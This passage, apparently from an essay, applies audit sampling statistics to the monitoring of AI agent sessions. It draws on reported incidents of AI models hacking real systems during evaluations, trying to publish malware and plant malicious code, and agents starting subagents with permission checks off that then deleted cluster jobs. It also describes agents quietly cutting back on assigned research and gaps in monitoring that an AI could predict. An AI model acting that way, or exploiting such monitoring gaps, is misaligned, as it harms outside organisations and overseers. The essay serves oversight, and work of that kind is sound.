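Both formulas also assume that the accounts contain either no error or exactly the tolerable amount. Leslie showed that if the error is equally likely to be just above or just below the limit, a clean sample of 115 leaves the auditor with a risk of almost 50%, because the auditor can't tell the two apart with a sample of that size. The same goes for failure rates of 0.99% and 1.01%. Leslie wanted auditors to eventually use a full range of possible error rates. Kinney doubted that this would change sample sizes much, and thought the imprecision of auditors' estimates might matter more.

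Four decades later, auditors still rarely use Bayesian methods, according to Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025) in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*. They argue for these methods because the usual significance test can't measure support for the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. In their example, an auditor finds no errors in 99 purchase orders and wants to know whether the error rate is at most 3%. From the test, the auditor learns only that there is no evidence against this.

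### A planning aid

The main defence of the formula is that it should not be taken so literally. The PCAOB says it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors", and offers it because some auditors find it useful for planning. Buckless (1989), in *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, notes that Cushing and Loebbecke, and Kinney in an earlier paper, accepted the formula for planning but rejected it for evaluating results. Kinney added that it identifies the factors that matter and the direction of their effects, and that nobody had shown that auditors who ignored it took larger samples.

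Leslie had already argued that a planning formula should be consistent with the one auditors need to evaluate the evidence afterwards. This is a fair criticism, since a company that plans 110 reviews will probably want to announce a conclusion if all 110 are clean. On its own, a clean random sample of 110 gives an upper limit of 2.7%, well above the tolerable 1%. The company can use the formula to decide how many sessions to read, but it should report 2.7% as the sample's result. If it wants to claim a rate below 1%, it should publish its figures for CR and AP and explain where they came from.

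### Which factors have data behind them

A company can choose how much audit risk to accept, and can set the level lower where failures would do more harm. The PCAOB uses 5% as an illustration, though Leslie complained in 1984 that 5% seemed to have become a standard.

Inherent risk is the hardest factor to estimate. Kinney compared the auditor to an airport security worker who must guess how many passengers would carry guns if nobody checked. The worker has never seen an airport without checks, and passengers act differently because they expect to be checked. AI developers are better placed to estimate inherent risk because they can run a copy of the model with its safeguards off. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic built a simulated version of one incident. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about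 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

But these are rates in one contrived scenario, and they don't give the chance that 1% of ordinary sessions would fail. Using 30% as the inherent risk in the worked case would raise TD above 100%, so the model would require no human review. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. Until someone solves it, setting inherent risk at 1 for planning is the sensible course.

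A low failure count in the deployment logs is a poor substitute, because it reflects the safeguards as well as the model. Kinney warned auditors about a similar mistake. Many were already lowering control risk for clients with low inherent risk, so multiplying by a separate inherent risk below 1 would count the low inherent risk twice.

To assess control risk, an auditor should be able to check in the logs whether the safeguards were switched on, and the company can replay known failures to see whether the safeguards would block them. Anthropic found that one set of its safeguards would have stopped all three of the incidents it examined closely, and another set would have stopped two. Such results help find weaknesses, but three incidents are far too few to support a control risk figure such as 50%.

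The company could estimate AP with *seeded cases*, known failures that it places among the sessions to see whether the screen finds them. These should be failures that have already got past the safeguards. It could also test the safeguards and the screen together, which avoids having to separate effects that nobody has observed separately. Kinney preferred to assess inherent risk and controls jointly for much the same reason. But seeded cases can only represent failures that someone has thought of. Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents in its tests before release because it had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

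TD is the only risk in the formula that the company can calculate from the sample size, provided it draws the sessions at random and its reviewers recognise failures. It can test the reviewers by planting known failures among the sessions they review and leaving those out of the final count.

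## Which records are on the list and what counts as one item

The result of a sample applies only to the sampling frame, the list of records from which the auditor drew it. Paragraph .17 of AS 2315 explains that an auditor can't find transactions a company left out of its books by sampling the ones it recorded. The auditor has to sample from a source that would include them. To look for missing sales, for example, the auditor can sample shipping documents and check that each has a matching entry in the books.

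In an audit of an AI service, the log takes the place of the books in a financial audit. Suppose that engineers at the example company ran 5,000 agent sessions with logging switched off, in addition to the million in the log, and that one in five of them, or 1,000, failed. A team that read every session in the log would find 460 failures and report a rate of 0.046%. The true rate would be 1,460 in 1,005,000, or 0.145%, which is above the tolerable rate of 0.1%.

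### The review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review that Anthropic began in response on 23 July. It covered 141,006 runs of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the test machines connected by mistake. The incidents involved six runs. Four attacked the same organisation and counted as one incident, and the other two incidents were single runs.

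Anthropic's frame was the set of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To compile it quickly, the company relied on AI agents to search for these runs. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its July post, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

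A random sample of 600 from the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones. A larger sample would have raised that chance, but the January run could not have been selected at any sample size.

US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the frame in August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered. He asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which by then it could not do.

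Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude *could have* obtained internet access. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the figure as the number of times that a model had open, unintended access. Six in 141,006 is therefore not the rate at which connected models attack real systems, which would be higher if only some of the runs were connected.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of *subagents* (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review.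 This process found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The wider scan is better evidence than the July review because it depended much less on correct guesses about which runs were connected. It also found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but those all came from one outside partner's evaluations, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds of incident. The frame was still incomplete, because it included "many" evaluations rather than all of them. It presumably also left out the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, because Anthropic planned to assess those transcripts separately.

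Routine monitoring had not caught any of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neglecting these evaluations was risky because the models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, were trying to hack into systems. The company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

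### Missing transcripts and missing flags

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed two further gaps. In one, the company did not log an employee's AI use, and the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to the security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off. The company found out when one subagent deleted many jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

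The other gap was in the contractor traffic that ran without biology filters for eleven months. The transcripts were stored without safety flags because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains. A reviewer who sampled from the list of flagged conversations in those months would have found none from the contractors and might have concluded that they were behaving well. Sampling from all stored transcripts could have turned up a contractor conversation.

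Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could repair some of the damage. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

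The company's previous risk report, in February, also contained a frame error. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and thinks the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely.

Part of Anthropic's case that the risk is still low depends on which records are in the frame. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), the company argues that a model set on causing harm would probably try many times, that many attempts would fall in monitored traffic, and that monitors would probably detect at least one. If each attempt independently has even a 0.2% chance of selection, there is a 95% chance that a monitor reads at least one of 1,500 attempts. But if all the attempts come from an unlogged account,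 the chance is zero however many there are. One agent's attempts could easily share an account, since they might all come from the same employee's set-up.

In thezvi's condensed version of the risk report, Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. The blogger proposes giving every output a small random chance of review, no matter how harmless it looks. At one chance in 50,000, the example company would read only about 20 extra sessions a month. Any logged session could then be reviewed, but this doesn't help with sessions that never reach the log.

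### Checking that the list is complete

Auditors can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with records that a different system produced, such as bills, network traffic or the list of jobs on a computing cluster. Suppose the example company's billing system charged for 1,012,000 sessions in a month, but the log contains only 1,000,000. The 12,000 missing sessions are 1.2% of the total. If the auditor knows nothing about them, they could all be failures, so no sample from the log could support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of all sessions fail. Supporting that claim without assumptions about the missing sessions would require a log that is more than 99.9% complete. The company could also investigate why the sessions are missing. If one server failed to upload its logs for an afternoon, the missing sessions are probably much like the others from that server.

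The auditor should match individual session identifiers as well as totals, because duplicate entries can hide missing ones. Billing records are less useful for staff and test runs, which may not appear on any customer's bill. For those, the auditor could compare the log with the computing time the models used.

An auditor can also start from an event and trace it back to its transcript, for example by drawing 100 outgoing connections at random from the firewall's records and looking for the session behind each one. In the same letter, Casar asked whether anyone had collected the evaluation environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had already accepted in July that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Complaints from outsiders can't replace this check, because victims may not notice an intrusion. When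 Anthropic first contacted the three affected organisations, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A company can also build its systems to make gaps easier to find. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, suggests having an independent service issue a receipt for each request before it goes through, recording the task's identifier and the settings in force. A program can then compare the incoming and outgoing records and report any mismatch. The commentary also advises keeping logging separate from blocking, so that nobody can switch off both at once, as happened with the contractor traffic. To test this, the auditor can send a marked session through every route to the model, including contractor platforms, test environments and employees' own scripts, and check which appear in the log.

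Compiling the list twice, by different methods, helps too. Anthropic noticed its missing transcripts only when it assembled a set for someone else. Two lists can even give an estimate of what both of them omit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one search finds 900 connected runs, another finds 800, and 720 runs are on both lists. The first search found 720 of the second's 800, or 90%. If it found 90% of all connected runs, there are about 1,000 in total:

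900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 980 different runs, so about 20 are on neither. This estimate assumes that the searches miss runs for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same label in the metadata, they will tend to miss the same runs, and the true total will be higher.

### Calls, runs and users

Once the list is complete, the auditor still has to decide what one item on it is. An agent's run can consist of hundreds of *calls*, each a single request to the model and its reply, and a sampling rate means different things for calls and for runs. Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of calls, the rate that Anthropic used for one class of internal traffic. For a run of 500 calls, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is

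1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The company could truthfully say that it had looked into most of its long runs. But if only one of the 500 calls in a run was harmful, the monitor would still have a 0.2% chance of reading it.

An agent's prompt usually contains the history of the run so far, so a monitor that reads prompts can notice a harmful action by reading any later call. If the harm occurs in call 100 and the full history stays in the prompt, calls 100 to 500 would all reveal it, and the chance of reading at least one of them is 55%. But long runs often don't fit in a prompt, so the software shortens the history. If the monitor reads only the model's replies, the chance of noticing the harm may be no higher than 0.2%. Anthropic has used both kinds of monitor.

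A sample of 0.2% of runs, read in full, takes about as much work to review as a sample of 0.2% of calls and is no more likely to include the harmful call, but the reviewer sees each call in context. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. At one point Claude Mythos 5 registered an email address, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the model needed it to publish malware on PyPI, the public registry of Python software.

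Context can also mislead. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from that run without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original model was during the incident. A reviewer who reads a whole run and finds the agent's explanation convincing may want to ask someone else to judge a few of the outputs without seeing the rest.

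Some failures are spread across several agents. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which agents with a shared notebook searched for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings, decided to only refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and the researchers learned what had happened only when someone read the notebook three days later. A reviewer who sampled one agent's datasets would probably have seen competent work.

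Misuse can also be spread across one person's sessions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models because each request in a hacking campaign can look harmless on its own. The company says it caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests. To find such cases, the auditor needs to sample users or accounts and read their sessions together. The auditor can't do this for customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data, because their transcripts are never in the sampling frame.

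The same issue affects how reassuring the contractor review is. The 50,000 people involved averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and someone could split a dangerous project into dozens of short conversations. Anthropic considers harm very unlikely partly because most conversations were short, but that argument would be stronger if reviewers had also grouped the conversations by person.

The choice of unit also affects each run's chance of selection. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included separate logs for subagents. A run with 20 subagents has 21 logs, so a random draw from the list of logs is 21 times as likely to pick one of its logs as to pick a run with a single log. An auditor who wants to estimate the proportion of *runs* that fail would have to correct for this or draw from a list of runs.

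### Sessions that resemble one another

An auditor who samples users and reads several sessions from each learns less than they would from the same number of sessions by different users. One person's sessions tend to involve similar requests and the same tools, so they are likely to go wrong in the same way. The four runs in Anthropic's largest incident are an extreme case, closer to one finding than to four. They were attempts at the same exercise, on a misconfigured machine, with a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website.

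Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which this kind of grouping increases the variance of an estimate. When the auditor reads m sessions from each user, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

r is the correlation between the results of two sessions from the same user. It is 0 if they are no more alike than sessions from different users, and 1 if all of a user's sessions turn out the same way. The formula comes from the variance of the total of one user's m results. If each result has variance v, the variance of the total is m × v, plus r × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of sessions. That equals m × v × (1 + (m − 1)r), which is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for m unrelated sessions.

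If the example company reads 600 sessions from 60 users, ten from each, and r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 600 sessions are worth 600 / 2.8, or about 214 independent ones. The value depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent sessions that the 600 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 414 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 |
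| 1 | 10 | 60 |

The auditor rarely knows r in advance. Earlier samples can provide an estimate, but a poor one if they contain few failures. The worst case is a fault that affects a few users in every session. Suppose the 20,000 sessions in stratum A come from 2,000 users with ten each, and all 200 failures come from 20 users with a faulty set-up. If the team reads every session from 60 randomly chosen users, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance rises to 99.8% if the team instead draws the same number of sessions, 600, individually from the stratum.

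The second method works because the auditor draws each session separately from the whole list. Some users will have several sessions in the sample, but the ordinary formulas still hold for that month's failure rate without correction. The design effect matters when the auditor first picks users, customers or afternoons and then reads several sessions from each. It also matters when the auditor wants to predict failures among next month's users, because ten sessions from one person provide little information about other people's sessions.

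Reading more than one session per user can still be worthwhile if it saves time. Suppose the first session from a user takes ten minutes to review and each further one takes five, because the reviewer already understands the set-up. Reviewing one session from each of 600 users would take 100 hours. In that time, the team could instead review two sessions from each of 400 users. With r at 0.2, those 800 sessions would give about as much information as 667 independent ones, slightly more than the 600. Ten sessions per user would allow about 1,090 reviews in the same time, but they would give only as much information as about 390 independent ones.

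## What a sample without failures proves

A random sample of 600 of the example company's sessions contains no failures in about three months out of four. The team can use such a sample to calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of all sessions fail. Each session drawn at random has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that n independently drawn sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

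(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 clean sessions this gives 0.498%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean.

The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Doctors know this shortcut as the *rule of three*, from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works even for fairly small samples. With 20 clean cases it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

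| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Months at 600 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with the sizes of eight published suites of test prompts for AI models. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. The largest has 2,100, too few to rule out a 0.1% rate.

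The upper limit can be far above the true failure rate, so it is not an estimate of that rate. The example service fails in 0.046% of sessions, and a clean sample of 600 gives a limit about eleven times as high. The 95% describes the method. An auditor who calculates limits this way over many audits will set them below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

The company tolerates failures in 0.1% of sessions, but one month of reviews without a failure only gives an upper limit five times that rate. The company could pool five months of reviews if the service stayed the same throughout. But even if the true failure rate were 0.046%, it would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one failure in those 2,995 sessions.

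### When the sample contains a failure

In the PCAOB's example, an auditor with a tolerable deviation rate of 5% can accept a sample of 60 items that contains no deviations. If the true rate were exactly 5%, there would be only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding none in 60 items.

If the auditor finds one deviation, the relevant figure is the chance of finding one or none at a true rate of 5%:

0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.6% + 14.5% ≈ 19%

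The PCAOB suggests a risk of 5% to 10% for auditors who want a number, so even one deviation is too many. In its own example, the PCAOB rejects the sample at "two or more" deviations, when the risk is at least 42%, and doesn't discuss a single deviation. An auditor could easily get this wrong, because one deviation in 60 is a sample rate of only 1.7%, well below the tolerable rate of 5%. To accept one deviation, the auditor would have had to plan for 93 items.

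The same reasoning gives an exact upper limit for any number of failures. The auditor looks for the rate at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson limit. For 600 randomly drawn sessions, the limits are:

| Failures found | Rate in the sample | Upper limit | Failures in a million sessions, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 5,000 |
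| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% | 7,900 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% | 12,900 |

Kaur calculated a two-sided version from a figure Anthropic published for an older model, Claude 2. The model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. This range applies to prompts rather than individual responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so outsiders couldn't calculate the rate a user would experience.

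### Why the size of the population matters for counts

An appendix to AS 2315 notes that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small. A sample of 600 is worth about as much from a log of 100 million sessions as from one of 20,000, because each random draw has the same chance p of hitting a failure. A small population helps only because the auditor has read a substantial part of it.

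| Sessions in the population | Most failures compatible with 600 clean reviews | As a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.40% |
| 20,000 | 98 | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | about 4,980 | 0.50% |
| 100,000,000 | about 498,000 | 0.50% |

The rate barely changes after the first few rows, but the number of failures grows with the population. If each failure could destroy a customer's data, the company should care about the number. A service that grows tenfold needs about ten times as many clean reviews to rule out the same number of failures.

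Sometimes an auditor is looking for a handful of bad items in a list of known length. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests, for example, found six bad runs among 141,006. Suppose that an auditor had drawn a random share f of all the runs. Each bad run would have had a chance of 1 − f of being left out, so the chance of missing all six would have been about (1 − f)⁶. Setting this to 5% gives

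f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

The auditor would have had to review about 55,400 runs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six. A 0.2% sample, or 282 runs, would have given about a 1.2% chance. Even the larger sample would probably have missed some of the six, and a 95% chance of drawing them all would have required reviewing 99% of the list. Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare, so an auditor who needs to find them has to search every run.

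### Allowing for failures that reviewers miss

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the upper limit after 600 sessions without a reported failure is about 1% instead of 0.5%.

OpenAI allowed for this when it looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe an automated audit of a sample of about 700,000 items. They assumed that the auditing system would always notice a kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, but might miss a rarer one. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the 5% risk of error among them, leaving 0.5% for each. A kind that occurred at a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance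 of appearing fewer than ten times.

The audit found no new kind, so the team concluded that any that existed had a rate below 0.00286%. These precautions made the limit about seven times as high as the 0.0004% that the rule of three would have given.

The weak point is the assumption that the system never misses something that appears ten times. The main evidence for it is that the method would, in retrospect, have caught one earlier problem before release. GPT-5.1 had used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, that behaviour was relatively common, so catching it is limited evidence that the method would catch subtler ones. The limit also applies only to the traffic they sampled, which excluded business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent.

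### How many audits it takes to find one failure

The same formula can be used in planning to find how many random checks give a good chance of finding a problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply it to research inside AI companies. They propose that independent auditors question researchers about work that AI systems may have largely produced, to check that the people responsible understand it. If they don't, the company has to pause development of that work until they do. The chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives these numbers of audits:

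| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues regard 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. That is enough to notice that understanding has broken down across a company, but much less useful for showing that all is well. If all 17 audits end in a pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 16%, so nearly one piece of work in six could still be something that nobody responsible understands.

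The table assumes that auditors choose work at random, without looking for signs of trouble, and that failures are independent. Independence is doubtful, since a team that has stopped reading its AI system's code has probably stopped for all its projects. If auditors pick several projects from the same few teams, they will need more audits than the table gives. The proposal normally lets auditors drop a candidate after a preliminary look, but it requires them to carry out any audit they selected at random. Otherwise they could drop the cases that looked fine, or the awkward ones, and the sample would no longer be random, so the formula would not apply.

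### What a prior adds

The probability that the failure rate is below some figure depends on both the sample and what was plausible before it, as in the audit risk model. Bayesian statisticians express what was plausible beforehand as a *prior*. The upper limit is calculated without a prior, so it doesn't give that probability.

Kaur's calculations illustrate how far a sample without failures can shift an opinion. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 trials without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, because a sample without failures was likely under both.

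A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is a common way to describe a prior over all possible rates. It works roughly as if the auditor had already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* items. After *r* failures in *n* new items, the parameters become *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might have been 95% sure beforehand that the new dye's rate was below 0.75%. With that prior, the doctor can be 95% sure after the 167 patients that the rate is below 0.11%.

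Most of that improvement comes from the prior, so the doctor needs good grounds for it. An auditor can't avoid this need by choosing a "neutral" prior, because Winkler and colleagues found that the usual candidates disagree when there are no failures. After 600 sessions without a failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 0.5%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.32%.

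For an AI service, the best source of a prior is probably earlier random samples. Suppose the company had also read 600 sessions in each of the previous five months and found no failures. If it starts from the prior that treats all rates as equally likely and gives the old sessions full weight, it can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.083%, which meets its tolerable rate of 0.1%. If it gives the old sessions half weight because the model was recently updated, the limit rises to 0.14%, which is above the tolerable rate. The conclusion depends on the company's judgment about how much the update changed, so it should publish that judgment with the result.

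Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious limit can mislead when used in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare genetic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the screening programme. With the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was under 2%. With a prior based on expert advice, it was about 5%. Similarly, if an AI company assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a screen that has just flagged its first session, it could take the flag less seriously than it should.

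### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A test that records only whether each response failed can't distinguish a model that came close to failing from one that didn't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring the probability that the model will respond harmfully. They can estimate this by running the prompt many times, or calculate it directly for a particular harmful answer. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts.

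The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the riskiest prompts. When the riskiest prompt's probability of producing a harmful response is written as a power of ten, the exponent should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, using invented figures, if the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The riskiest in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict harmful responses before observing any.

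Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The larger sets of prompts were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and attackers can easily violate that assumption by adapting to the model.

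Forecasts did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the pattern continues beyond the test set, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear among real users, the forecast describes only the other kinds. Their result comes from one dataset and a narrow measure of harm, but it is a serious warning because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

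Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a different method, importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for this by weighting each output according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas 500 samples from the original model without a failure would rule out only rates above 0.6%. But each estimate covers only one prompt, so a developer would still need to know how often users send prompts like it.

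Both methods require running the model again, so the example company's reviewers can't apply them to stored transcripts, which record only one response to each prompt. The company could instead rerun a random sample of prompts many times and have another model grade the responses. That would be harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that may have changed.

### Why the bound requires random selection

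The formula (1 − p)ⁿ works because each random draw has a chance p of picking a failure. When a reviewer chooses the sessions, that chance depends on how the reviewer's choices relate to the failures, which nobody knows. Suppose an engineer reads 600 sessions in which an agent touched the billing database, and all are clean. Dividing 3 by 600 gives 0.5%, but this doesn't limit the failure rate of the whole service. Without some assumption about the other 999,400 sessions, the engineer can't rule out that all of them are failures.

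The engineer might reply that these were the riskiest sessions, so the rest should be even better. The bound does hold if the engineer picked the sessions at random from a group that fails at least as often as average. If that group fails ten times as often as average, the upper limit for the whole service falls to 0.05%, which would meet the company's target. But the factor of ten is the engineer's opinion, and the 600 clean sessions don't test it.

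Haphazard selection has a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer clicks around the log but never opens the longest 10% of transcripts. Even if the choice among the other 90% is as good as random, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole log is still 10.4% after 600 clean sessions, because every long transcript could be a failure.

Handwritten test prompts are also a judgmental sample. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A model that passes such a test may do well against attackers who write similar prompts, but the result gives no upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use.

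A targeted search can still provide measurable evidence of another kind. Kaur suggests testing the search on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. If it finds harmful behaviour in 90% of the unsafe models and 10% of the acceptable ones, then finding nothing in a new model multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by nine. The whole search counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

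## Acceptance sampling: rules for passing or rejecting a batch

After reading a sample, a team still has to decide what to do with the output it has not read. Manufacturers make this decision by *acceptance sampling*. They draw a random sample from each batch, count the defects, and pass or reject the whole batch by a rule set in advance. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the theory at Bell Laboratories and published it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). The US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War because, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains, testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

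### How a plan works

In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), Dodge and Romig define a *lot*, or batch, as a collection of pieces from a common source offered for acceptance at one time. A plan for judging it has a sample size, n, and an *acceptance number*, c, the most failures the sample may contain. The inspector draws n pieces at random. If c or fewer fail, the inspector accepts the batch. If more fail, the inspector examines every remaining piece and corrects or replaces the bad ones.

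Dodge and Romig used the number of failures only to decide what to do next, not to estimate the batch's failure rate, and they judged a plan by its results over many batches. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a batch whose failure rate is at a limit the buyer considers too high. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch of satisfactory quality. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives customary values of 10% for the consumer's risk and 5% for the producer's.

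The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan gives the chance that a batch passes at each possible failure rate p. For a batch much larger than the sample, that chance is the sum, for every k from 0 to c, of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When c is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a sample contains no failures.

### Two plans for 20,000 agent sessions

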